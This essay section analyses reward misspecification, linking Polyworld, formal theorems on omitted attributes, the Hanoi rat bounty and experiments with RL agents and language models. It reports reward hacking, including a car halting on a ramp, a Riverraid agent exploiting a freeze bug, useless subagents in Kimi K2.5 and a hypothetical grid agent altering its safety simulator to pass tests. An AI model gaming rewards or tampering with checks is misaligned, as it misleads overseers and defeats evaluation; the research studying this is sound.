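It is less certain whether energy explains why parents do this. *Water mold infection but not paternity induces selective filial cannibalism*, a study of a goby, says that energy-based explanations dominate the literature, although experiments have often failed to find a clear effect of the parent's need for food. The gobies ate eggs selectively in response to infection. *Filial cannibalism of Nabis pseudoferus is not evolutionarily optimal foraging strategy*, a mathematical analysis of a predatory insect, ruled out food as a sufficient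 reason for mothers to eat their young. It suggests that a mother with a territory may instead benefit because cannibalism changes how quickly other prey nearby becomes scarce.

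## Formal results on costs that an objective leaves out

Yaeger left a cost out of Polyworld's energy rules. A designer can also leave something out of the objective, and researchers have tried to prove when an optimiser will sacrifice what was left out. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a well-known informal version of this claim in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). If an objective depends on only some of a system's variables, he wrote, the optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them.

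*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that this is not obviously true. It is likely when the optimiser pushes the named variables to values that would not normally occur, but less likely when they only have to reach an ordinary value. A fishing fleet may empty the sea if it lands as much as it can, but may leave most of the fish if it needs only ten tonnes.

### When everything draws on the same supply

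Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a formal version of the claim in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world, each with a lower bound, and the person's utility U rises with every attribute. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, determines which states s are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so once the constraint binds, the world can have more of one attribute only if it has less of another.

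A person gives a robot a proxy utility that rises with some of the attributes the person cares about and ignores the rest. The robot then changes the world in small steps until the proxy is as high as it can go.

The smallest example has two goods in amounts x and y, with x + y = 10. The true value is ln x + ln y, so each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before, but the robot maximises only x.

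| x (the proxy) | y (omitted) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

A robot that starts at x = 2 raises the true value at first. After the even split, each further unit of x lowers it. The true value ends at about −0.01 if y cannot fall below 0.1, and much lower if the bound is 0.001.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot settles in some state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound. If y were above its bound, the robot could lower y slightly and use the shared supply this frees to raise x. That would increase the proxy, so the robot could not have settled there. They add that this outcome may not be bad, since the lower bound might be an acceptable level.

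Their main theorem gives a condition under which the harm has no limit. If, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is closed and bounded, then optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute eventually brings utility down to or below any given level, however low, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The proof extends the same exchange. A closed and bounded set contains a state with the set's highest proxy value. From that state, the robot can trade a little of the omitted attribute for a named one, which raises the proxy above its value anywhere in the set. A robot that keeps optimising must therefore leave the set, and every state outside it is worse than u.

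The two goods meet this condition if we measure each by its logarithm. The logarithm of y falls without limit as y approaches zero, but neither logarithm can exceed ln 10. A state with a decent total therefore cannot have an extreme value of either.

The theorem also has a converse. If the set is unbounded for some u, there is a proxy that omits an attribute but can be maximised in a way that keeps returning to states at least as good as u. Suppose the true value were x + y. The robot would still drain y to its lower bound, but each lost unit of y would become a unit of x, so the total would stay at 10. Competition for a shared supply is therefore not enough to guarantee a loss of true value; trading one attribute for another must also become less favourable as it continues.

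The paper's example is a website that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A robot that maximises the sum of revenue and engagement ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, every pair of attributes used as a proxy eventually left utility lower than at the start. The loss is limited under this constraint, however, because the square of a negative amount also counts towards the 100.

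### Limited impact and repeated correction

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that must leave the omitted attributes unchanged. With a suitable proxy, any increase in the proxy also increases the true value. From x = 2 and y = 5, which uses seven of the ten units, the robot can raise x to 5 and the true value from 2.30 to 3.22. From x = 2 and y = 8, it cannot raise x, because y uses the other eight units. The designer also has to make the robot protect many attributes that nobody has written down, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is difficult.

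They also consider letting the person change the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because before the first check a robot could destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a named one. The safest choice in the worst case is therefore to switch it off immediately.

They therefore assume an efficient robot, which takes from the omitted attributes only what it can use for the named ones. The person names the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of the shared supply. At x = 2 and y = 8, the sensitivities are 1/2 and 1/8, so the person names x. When x reaches 5, the sensitivities are equal and the person stops the robot.

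The person must check often enough. If the robot moves one unit between checks, the person can stop it at x = 5. If it moves seven, it reaches x = 9 and y = 1 before the first check, and the true value has dropped from 2.77 to 2.20.

Combining the two methods gives the strongest guarantee, which is that the process converges on the best possible state. At each check, the person names the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot trades only between those. The guarantee holds provided the robot can avoid all other effects and the person knows which attributes currently matter most, including those they could not have listed at the start.

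### Paying for work that can be measured

Economists had already studied a similar problem with people. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes an employer who can measure only some of an employee's work. One of its examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test results. Critics feared that teachers would neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking and concentrate on the basic skills that the tests cover.

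Suppose a teacher receives a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured effort. If the test measures that effort exactly, the best bonus is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × k

where B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of measured and unmeasured effort is worth to the school, and k is how much unmeasured effort the teacher drops for each extra unit of measured effort. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and k is 0.5, the best bonus is 6. If the two kinds of teaching support each other, so that k is −0.5, it rises to 14. If B₂ is 12 and k is 1, it is −2, and the school would do better to discourage work on the tested skills.

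In some cases the best contract pays a flat fee with no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom imagine a builder who will work a certain number of hours for a flat fee and does not mind how to divide them between speed and care. The customer can measure speed but not care. Any bonus for speed would lead the builder to put all effort into speed, and a job done without care is worthless.

The flat fee works because the builder is willing to do some careful work without a bonus. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot lacks this willingness because it optimizes only its proxy. Holmstrom and Milgrom's employer can also forbid competing activities, or give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another.

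Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents. Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its work, of which an evaluation covers only some. A number λ between 0 and 1 says how far the evaluation, as opposed to the designer's real aims, drives its behaviour. The agent gives each quality this weight:

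- evaluated: λ × reward weight + (1 − λ) × true weight
- not evaluated: (1 − λ) × true weight

One paper proves that an agent puts too little effort into the qualities that its evaluation omits, and that the result is always worse than the best possible one. It concludes that reward hacking is a structural effect of limited evaluation, not a bug that developers can fix.

The proof does not show that the loss is large. Suppose two qualities each have a true weight of 1, the reward puts a weight of 1 on the first only, λ is 0.5, and the agent has ten units of effort. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The agent spends 8 units on the evaluated quality and 2 on the other, for a true total of 4.24. An even split would give 4.47, so the loss is about 5%. Because the agent still gives some weight to the real aims, it avoids the collapse that occurs in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's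 model.

### How far these models fit the cannibals

All of these models divide a limited supply, whereas Polyworld's free births added to the supply. In the two-good example, a free birth would correspond to a rule that lets x rise while y stays the same, so the total passes 10. Yaeger's repair removed the equivalent rule from Polyworld.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model fits Polyworld better if the complex behaviour Yaeger hoped for is treated as the true utility and reproduction as the proxy. Neurons, synapses and movement all used energy that could have gone into offspring. In the model, free energy would not have changed the outcome, since a robot with a thousand units to divide instead of ten still leaves y, the omitted attribute, at its lower bound. But in Polyworld complex behaviour could also help an agent survive and breed. The model excludes this possibility, because an omitted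 attribute there never helps to produce a named one.

The multitask model fits less well because Polyworld's agents were not paid. The model's distinction between tasks that compete and those that support each other is still useful, because staying near others gave the cannibals both mates and food.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a mistake closer to the one in Polyworld's start-up score, which rewarded agents for eating and for having energy left at death. Both are means to survival and reproduction, and the paper proves that even a small reward for a means can keep an agent from its real goal.

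In an invented example, an agent earns 1,000 points for reaching the goal but can reach it only once every 100 steps, so it averages at most 10 points per step. If the proxy also gives 50 points for each step spent at a halfway point, the agent scores five times as much by staying there and never reaching the goal. This mistake could have affected Polyworld only during its start-up phase.

### When a new price moves the problem

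Yaeger's repair put a price on births. In the multitask model, a new price on one thing changes how much effort everything else receives. Take the earlier numbers for Wang and Huang's model, but with three equally valuable qualities and twelve units of effort:

| What the evaluation rewards | Effort on first | Effort on second | Effort on third | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 8 | 2 | 2 | 5.66 |
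| First and second | 5.33 | 5.33 | 1.33 | 5.77 |
| First, and second at five times the weight | 1.17 | 10.54 | 0.29 | 4.87 |
| Best split | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6.00 |

Rewarding the second quality diverts effort from the third but still improves the total, although too large a reward leaves the designer worse off than before the correction. A partial fix can therefore be worth making even if it moves some of the problem elsewhere, but only if the reward is about the right size.

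Holmstrom and Milgrom describe the same problem in factories. If an employer pays by the piece, workers may sacrifice quality for volume. If the employer then finds a way to guarantee quality, the workers may neglect or abuse the shared machines. Similarly, when Jha and colleagues counted each instruction against the owner of the memory it ran in, programs evolved that ran from their partner's half of the memory.

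Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine an agent that manages an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. A designer could forbid either trick after discovering it, but they argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

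Wang and Huang give a reason to expect the list to grow. They assume that an AI agent's tools can go wrong in pairs as well as individually. Ten tools form 45 pairs, so there are 55 things to check. With twenty tools, there are 210. A developer who can run five checks per tool covers 50 of the 55 but only 100 of the 210. How much this matters depends on how many pairs interact, which Wang and Huang assume rather than measure.

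A rule that conserves energy needs no such list, but it protects only energy.

### How strict a safe proxy has to be

Skalse and colleagues define a proxy as unsafe if it and the true reward rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner.

If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, even though the bedroom and kitchen together are worth more to the owner. If it rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen, it is unhackable. The robot may have no reason to clean the kitchen, but whenever one choice of rooms scores higher on the proxy than another, it is worth at least as much to the owner.

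That safety depends on the robot either cleaning a room or leaving it. Suppose it can also act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic, and does so 90% of the time, scores 0.9 on the proxy and is worth 0.9 to the owner. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner. The proxy ranks the first policy higher even though the second is worth more to the owner, so the proxy is hackable.

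Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The result also holds when only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that for a finite set of policies that differ in what they do, some useful unhackable proxy other than an exact copy always exists, though a designer may not find it. If a clean kitchen is worth 3, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean attic 1, a proxy that counts clean rooms is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

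They call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily lead to hacking. The definition counts pairs of policies that no search is likely to encounter. A robot learning to wash dishes will not find a policy that solves climate change, so it hardly matters that the proxy would rank such a policy too low.

In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues proposed their less strict definition, which compares the result of optimisation with a baseline such as typical human driving. Suppose the baseline in the two-good example is x = 2 and y = 8. Near this baseline, higher x goes with a higher true value. If y cannot fall below 3, maximising x gives a true value of 3.04, compared with 2.77 at the baseline, so the proxy is not hackable under this definition, although it misses the best split. If y can fall to 0.1, maximising x gives a true value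 below the baseline's, so the proxy is hackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses this definition to guarantee that, under its assumptions, optimising the repaired reward does no worse than the baseline.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports an objection by Neth that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that ignore some attributes completely. A designer might instead use a simplified proxy that responds to every attribute. Cross and colleagues find conditions under which some proxies of this kind are still catastrophic, meaning that unlimited optimisation drives true value to its lowest level.

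They also study agents that may misjudge a limited share of possible states. In their railway example, an agent sets two switches, which gives four possible outcomes. It values three correctly but gives the highest value to the one where the trains crash. This agent would pass a test that allows one error in four, and would then cause the crash.

They prove that if people regard no state as perfect, any test that tolerates even one error can pass a catastrophic agent. The more perfect states there are, the more errors a catastrophic agent must make. If 50 of 1,000 states are perfect, it must make at least 51, because it has to undervalue all 50 and overvalue a terrible one. These results show that such an agent could pass, but not that training is likely to produce one. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes a similarly limited claim, that the error measured against a developer's real goal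 can be arbitrarily large even when the stated objective is almost perfectly optimised.

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about people's preferences a safe objective must contain. Their lower bound is

bits of information ≥ D ÷ p

Here p is a capable agent's chance of bringing about the outcome that is easiest to reach, if it tries. D is the gap between the lowest acceptable true reward and the reward from optimising an arbitrary objective.

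If those two rewards are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes, a small file. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive amount because they suppose describing one safe outcome could take terabytes and the designer might need millions or billions of them. Their pessimism therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are. The theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. They relax this assumption by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups.

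### When an omission does little harm

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that not every proxy becomes harmful and that stronger optimisation does not always reduce true performance. The models above suggest some of the reasons.

An omitted attribute does not always compete with the rewarded ones. If x and y can each reach 5 whatever the other's value, a robot that maximises x gains nothing by lowering y. It also gains nothing by protecting y, so it may still damage y by accident. In other cases, the same effort improves both attributes. Wang and Huang give the example of careful reasoning, which can make an answer more accurate and more coherent even if the evaluation checks only accuracy. They argue that this overlap reduces the neglect of unevaluated qualities but eliminates it only if the overlap is perfect.

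A designer can also stop optimisation early. The robot that started at x = 2 did only good until x reached 5. Marklund and colleagues prove a general version, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Even with very little information about what people want, optimising some proxy to some limited degree beats acting with no information, as long as the policies that looked equally good beforehand actually differ. The result does not tell a designer where to stop. In the two-good example, finding the right point requires measuring y, which the designer left out.

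Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit optimisation directly, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-scoring fraction of actions. Suppose an agent has 1,000 options, and the highest-scoring one is a disaster that the proxy misjudges. A maximiser always chooses it, while a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% has a 1% chance of choosing it. Over a hundred independent decisions like this, the quantilizer still has about a 63% chance of choosing at least one disaster.

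## Omitted costs in bounties and in trained AI systems

A government that pays a bounty for each dead pest faces a problem much like Yaeger's. It doesn't charge anyone for producing more pests, so people can make money by breeding and killing them, as long as the bounty exceeds the cost of raising them.

### The Hanoi rat bounty

In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi was paying people to kill rats to try to stop bubonic plague. The historian Michael Vann reconstructed the episode in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* (2018). He had found a colonial file that listed the rats killed in each district each day, from about March or April to July. The total was 500 on the first day and 700 on the second. By 21 June the daily total had reached 20,112, according to Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre*.

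After labour strikes and less progress than they wanted, officials offered the public one cent per rat, paid for each severed tail handed in. Officials then began to notice live rats without tails, because catchers were cutting off the tails and putting the animals back in the sewers, where they could breed. According to Culture Trip, a travel site, people also smuggled rats into the city and farmed them, and the government soon abolished the scheme.

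The high daily totals are not evidence of farming, because the killing began before officials opened the bounty to the public. Saigoneer notes that the records are disorganised and incomplete, so it is probably impossible to work out how many tails came from farmed rats. Plague killed at least 263 people in Hanoi in 1906, but this does not show that the bounty made the disease worse.

Cutting tails and farming rats exploited different weaknesses. Suppose that raising a rat costs 0.3 cents, and compare the actual rule with two alternatives:

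| What a person does | Change in live rats | One cent per tail | One cent per body | One cent per body, minus one cent per rat added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kills a wild rat | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cuts off a tail and releases the rat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Raises a rat and kills it | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

Asking for whole bodies would have ended the tail-cutting but not the farming. To make farming unprofitable, the government would have had to charge for each extra rat, much as Yaeger took energy from parents for each child. The same kind of deduction would have made circling worthless to the bicycle agent. Officials in Hanoi could not have enforced such a charge, since they had no way to see rats being born or carried into the city.

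The people of Hanoi also differed from the Polyworld cannibals in that they understood what they were doing. Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902* quotes Vann calling the episode "a story of the supposedly powerless outsmarting the powerful".

### The cobras of Delhi

This kind of failure is often called the "cobra effect". In the usual story, the British rulers of Delhi offered a bounty for dead cobras, and residents bred cobras to collect it. When the government found out and cancelled the bounty, the breeders released their now worthless snakes, and Delhi had more cobras than before.

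Le Breton's *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* (2024) finds little evidence for the story of the cobra bounty and traces the term "cobra effect" to a 2001 book by the German economist Horst Siebert. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) calls the story apocryphal. People who tell it can be vague about basic facts. For example, The Dish's *When A Bounty Produces A Bounty* (2012) quotes a finance professor who attributes the bounty to "the British governor, or whoever".

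The story still clearly illustrates how a bounty could fail, but it is not evidence that bounties do fail this way. The Hanoi case provides that evidence, at least for the tail-cutting.

### Three causes that look alike

Hanoi's tail-cutters exploited a faulty measurement, because the bounty treated a tail as proof that a rat had died when it wasn't. The farmers exploited an omitted cost, because their rats were dead but the bounty didn't account for the rats they had added. A catcher who misread the notice and brought in mice would have earned nothing, and neither explanation would fit his failure.

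Faulty measurements and omitted costs overlap somewhat, since a count of dead rats is also a poor measure of how many live ones remain. But the distinction helps in choosing a repair. Requiring better proof of death would not stop people from farming rats, and charging for extra rats would not stop tail-cutting. Neither repair would help a catcher who cannot read the notice.

For a trained AI system, a sensible first check is whether the behaviour scored well on the objective the system was given. If it scored badly, the system was not exploiting that objective, though it may have learned the behaviour from a different objective in training. If it scored well, researchers can add the missing penalty or replace the measurement and see whether the behaviour stops.

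### Faulty rewards and more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained reinforcement learning agents on nine deliberately flawed proxy objectives in four simulated environments, then measured how well the agents did by the true reward.

In the traffic environment, the agent controls the acceleration of a few cars among others that drive roughly as people do. In the pandemic environment, based on data from Austin, Texas, another agent raises, lowers or maintains the level of social distancing, which has five settings. A third agent chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The last plays Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies.

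Pan and colleagues sorted the faults into three kinds. In a "misweighting", designers include the right considerations but give one too much or too little weight. In an "ontological" fault, they use a different quantity to stand for the same idea, such as using average speed to represent short journeys. In a "scope" fault, they measure the right thing in too small an area.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Kind | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden change? |
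|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of journey time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | Misweighting | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
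| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The researchers varied the agents' capability mainly by changing the size of their neural networks, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand depending on the environment. Larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. The true reward fell for only one of the four misweightings but for four of the other five faults. The researchers chose the faults themselves, and nine cases are too few to establish that underweighting a cost is safer than leaving it out. The result also depends on what "more capable" means. Larger networks did not lower the true reward with the Riverraid proxy that undervalued smooth movement, but longer training eventually did.

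The clearest sudden change happened where cars join a highway from a ramp. The proxy rewarded average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Suppose 20 cars on the highway travel at 25 metres per second if one car waits on the ramp, and all 21 travel at 22 if it merges. Waiting gives an average speed of 23.8, so it scores higher on the proxy, although the car on the ramp never arrives. The designer wanted short journeys and did score something meant to represent them, but the measurement was faulty.

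### What the omitted costs did

The pandemic agent is a closer match for Yaeger's omission. Its proxy included infections and the severity of restrictions but left out the political cost of those restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones, before the public could see many people falling ill. This kept intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this strategy as a failure because strict rules without visible illness may provoke unrest.

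Many people would consider that a good policy. Whether the omission did harm depends on how much the political cost matters, which the researchers decided when they wrote the true reward.

The glucose agent raises the same difficulty. Its proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so about 4,200 extra units cost as much as one visit. They estimated that the larger network's treatment cost more overall. A patient who cannot afford the insulin might agree that this is worse, but one with good insurance would probably prefer the lower risk.

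In both environments, the agent did what it was rewarded for and ignored something the reward did not penalize. This is the kind of neglect described by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on omitted attributes. Unlike the parents in Polyworld, the agent did not gain a free resource it could use.

One Riverraid case does resemble the physics exploits. Some agents trained to survive without shooting found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the simulation kept running, so they collected reward for staying alive without firing. Because the bug was in the environment, no change to the reward weights would have fixed it.

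Most of the proxies that caused trouble correlated positively with the true reward, even in the trained agents, so a proxy can look sound in ordinary use and still fail. The researchers also tested whether a program could detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. For the pandemic agents, one detector gave a bad policy a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one only 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Another reached 88% but did poorly on one of the traffic tasks.

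These were small networks, each trained for one task. Later research has moved on to language models that use tools, write programs and start other agents. These models are scored differently, and the actions they can take without a penalty are also different.

### An agent rewarded for creating subagents

The closest recent case to free offspring comes from Kimi K2.5, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes training one model, the orchestrator, to divide a task among subagents that work at the same time. Training changes only the orchestrator, and the subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model.

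An untrained orchestrator may never discover that dividing the work helps. It can settle into doing everything alone, which the developers call "serial collapse". They therefore added a reward for creating subagents:

reward = λ₁ × parallel reward + λ₂ × finish reward + task reward

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the first two terms count. The parallel reward encourages the orchestrator to start subagents. By itself, this reward can lead to what the report calls "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator starts many subagents without dividing the task in any meaningful way. The developers classify this as reward hacking.

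To repair this, the developers made the finish reward depend on how many of the assigned subtasks the subagents complete. They also reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end only the result of the task counts.

An invented example shows why they might want both. Suppose each subagent earns a bonus of 0.02, a solved task earns 1, and the finish reward is 0.5 if every subtask is completed. A useful division into five subtasks solves the task 60% of the time.

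| What the orchestrator does | Task and parallel rewards | With the finish reward added | With both bonuses reduced to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts 5 useful subagents, which all finish | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Starts 50 subagents that finish nothing | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Starts 50 subagents with trivial subtasks, which all finish | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 |

The finish reward makes useful work earn more than creating subagents that accomplish nothing. But an orchestrator could still gain reward by assigning trivial subtasks, and only removing the bonuses prevents that here. This is deduced from the form of the reward, and the report does not describe an orchestrator that did it.

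There is little evidence for spurious parallelism. The developers define the behaviour when they explain the finish reward, but they do not say there how often it occurred or compare the model with one trained without that reward. They may have seen it often, or they may mainly have wanted to prevent it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists the same failure as "pseudo-parallelism" and cites Kimi's method as a remedy, but notes that the developers have not published exactly how they reduced the bonuses.

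Spurious parallelism also differs from Yaeger's mistake. Births in Polyworld were free, whereas Kimi's developers rewarded the orchestrator for each subagent it created. The number of subagents was a faulty measure of useful parallel work, and it was easier to exploit because there was no penalty for useless subagents.

*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) also rewards parallel calls, but it limits the problem in another way, by giving a single fixed bonus if the number of calls in a round meets a threshold. If the threshold were four, a hundred calls would earn no more than four would. It adds a separate reward for efficiency, which depends partly on length.

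### Time saved and work wasted

Kimi's developers also limited the time that the orchestrator could use, measured in what they call critical steps. For each stage of a task, they add the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the longest-running subagent)

Critical steps measure time but not the total amount of work. Starting more subagents improves this number only if it shortens the longest branch, and extra subagents do not make it worse as long as they finish before the slowest one.

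*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) records both. It measures the longest branch, and also the total work of all the agents, which it calls the sequential-equivalent cost. Dividing the total by the longest path gives a figure for speedup. Take a task that needs 24 steps of real work, with one further step for the orchestrator to hand it out:

| Plan | Critical steps | Total steps | Total ÷ critical |
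|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 24 | 24 | 1.0 |
| Three subagents take 10, 8 and 6 steps | 11 | 25 | 2.3 |
| Three subagents take 8 steps each | 9 | 25 | 2.8 |
| Subagents take 10, 8 and 6 steps, and 20 more waste 5 steps each | 11 | 125 | 11.4 |

The last plan takes as long as the second and does five times the work, yet its speedup figure is by far the highest. The figure is useful for comparing ways to run the same workload, but using it as a reward would encourage agents to add unnecessary work. *From Delegation to Coordination* uses it only to evaluate its agents.

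*SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models as orchestrators, found that running more subagents at once did not reliably save more time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most in parallel. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran slightly fewer and saved at least as much time, while Gemini 3 Flash ran a moderate number and saved the most. Kimi's training bonus could explain its result, but so could one slow subagent holding up a sensible plan. *SwarmBench* calculates the time saving by dividing the time the work would have taken in sequence by the time it actually took, so padding could distort this figure too.

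The extra work can be expensive. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), researchers had agents build software repositories with and without parallel subagents. Each run ended when the agent declared the task complete. On randomly drawn tasks, subagents multiplied the cost severalfold and raised the final score only slightly. A single agent could achieve part of that gain by checking its own work or starting again with a fresh context. Subagents did better in longer runs and eventually overtook a single agent at equal cost, unless their code broke.

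This is not evidence of an exploit. The subagents contributed something, and the experiment does not establish that the agents used them because they were free. A customer who cares only about the score might want the agents to use them. To show that an omitted cost was responsible, researchers would have to charge the agent for its subagents and see whether it started fewer.

### Putting a price on tokens

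Kimi's developers did run a test of this kind on tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Training that rewards only correct answers does little to discourage long ones. Their method, Toggle, alternates between two training phases. In one, a correct answer earns nothing if it exceeds a token budget for that problem. In the other, the model can write up to the usual maximum.

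The budget applies only to problems that the model solves often enough. Suppose the threshold is 75% and the model attempts each problem eight times. A correct answer that is longer than the budget allows loses its reward if the model solved that problem seven times, but earns the full reward if the model solved it only three times.

On an earlier model, K2 Thinking, Toggle reduced output by 25 to 30% on average, with a negligible effect on performance. The model repeated fewer checks and did fewer mechanical calculations. This is better evidence than any of the subagent studies that a model overuses an action when training penalises it too little, because the developers changed the penalty and the behaviour changed with it. However, they were evaluating their own method, and K2 Thinking's tokens may have been lightly penalised before Toggle rather than not penalised at all, since the developers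 had used budgets in earlier training.

They also found that models trained under rigid token limits learned to cut their reasoning short and kept doing so when they had more tokens available, which made them worse at hard problems. The training phases without a budget are meant to prevent this. Requiring energy for births in a simulation could go wrong in a similar way if the requirement were so high that agents stopped reproducing even when food was plentiful.

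### Language models with enough already

An agent that maximizes its income will use any free source of it, but an agent with a target amount should stop once it reaches the target. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models stop. The tests used two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in sets of ten 100-step trials.

In one task, two models each had to keep a single quantity close to a target while random changes pushed it up and down. At each step, the model chose how much to consume, and when the quantity was too high, the model only had to wait. Both models mostly succeeded.

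Another task had two such quantities, each with a target of 100, and consuming more of one did not reduce the other. Both models sometimes raised one quantity far above its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini managed the first few steps well, then began to consume more and more of the second resource. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units at a time, although the quantity was already almost 11,000 above its target.

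In a third task, the model collected two resources with diminishing returns, so a balance was better than a large amount of either. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one trial with fairly even choices, but at every step from the eleventh to the last it put all ten units into the first resource. It finished with 1,076 of that resource and 154 of the other. If the value of each were its square root, an even split of the same total would have been worth about 10% more. An explicit hint to balance the two improved results but did not eliminate the failures.

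The remaining task was to harvest a resource that grows back. GPT-4o mini often let the stock grow to its maximum and then harvested too little, while Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much and slowed the regrowth. Harvesting too little does not look like runaway maximisation, so the models did not all fail in the same way.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the failures resemble an optimiser running out of control. The worst trials do, but they were not reward hacking, because the instructions stated the targets and a model 11,000 units above one of them was failing by the score it had been given. Competition for a shared supply cannot explain the two-target results either, because the quantities did not compete.

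When the models had one target, they mostly held it, even though they could choose how much to consume. The lack of a charge for consumption therefore doesn't seem to explain the damage they did in the two-target task, where a model could take 325 units as easily as none. A charge might still have limited that damage.

The researchers offer several explanations for the runaway consumption. A model may copy the pattern of its own recent actions, so that a few increases in a row lead to more. Long repetition may disturb its internal state. Or training may have taught it to add separate rewards linearly, in which case putting everything into one goal is often good enough. If so, the fault would be in the training objective rather than the test objective. To decide between these explanations, researchers could remove the record of past actions from the model's input. If the runaway consumption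 stopped, copying would be the likely cause.

The trials do not show how common the problem is. Pihlakas and Kuriakose published selected extracts and the raw logs but no overall scores, because they wanted to describe types of failure rather than rank models. Both models are well behind current ones, which may hold two targets easily or fail in some other way.
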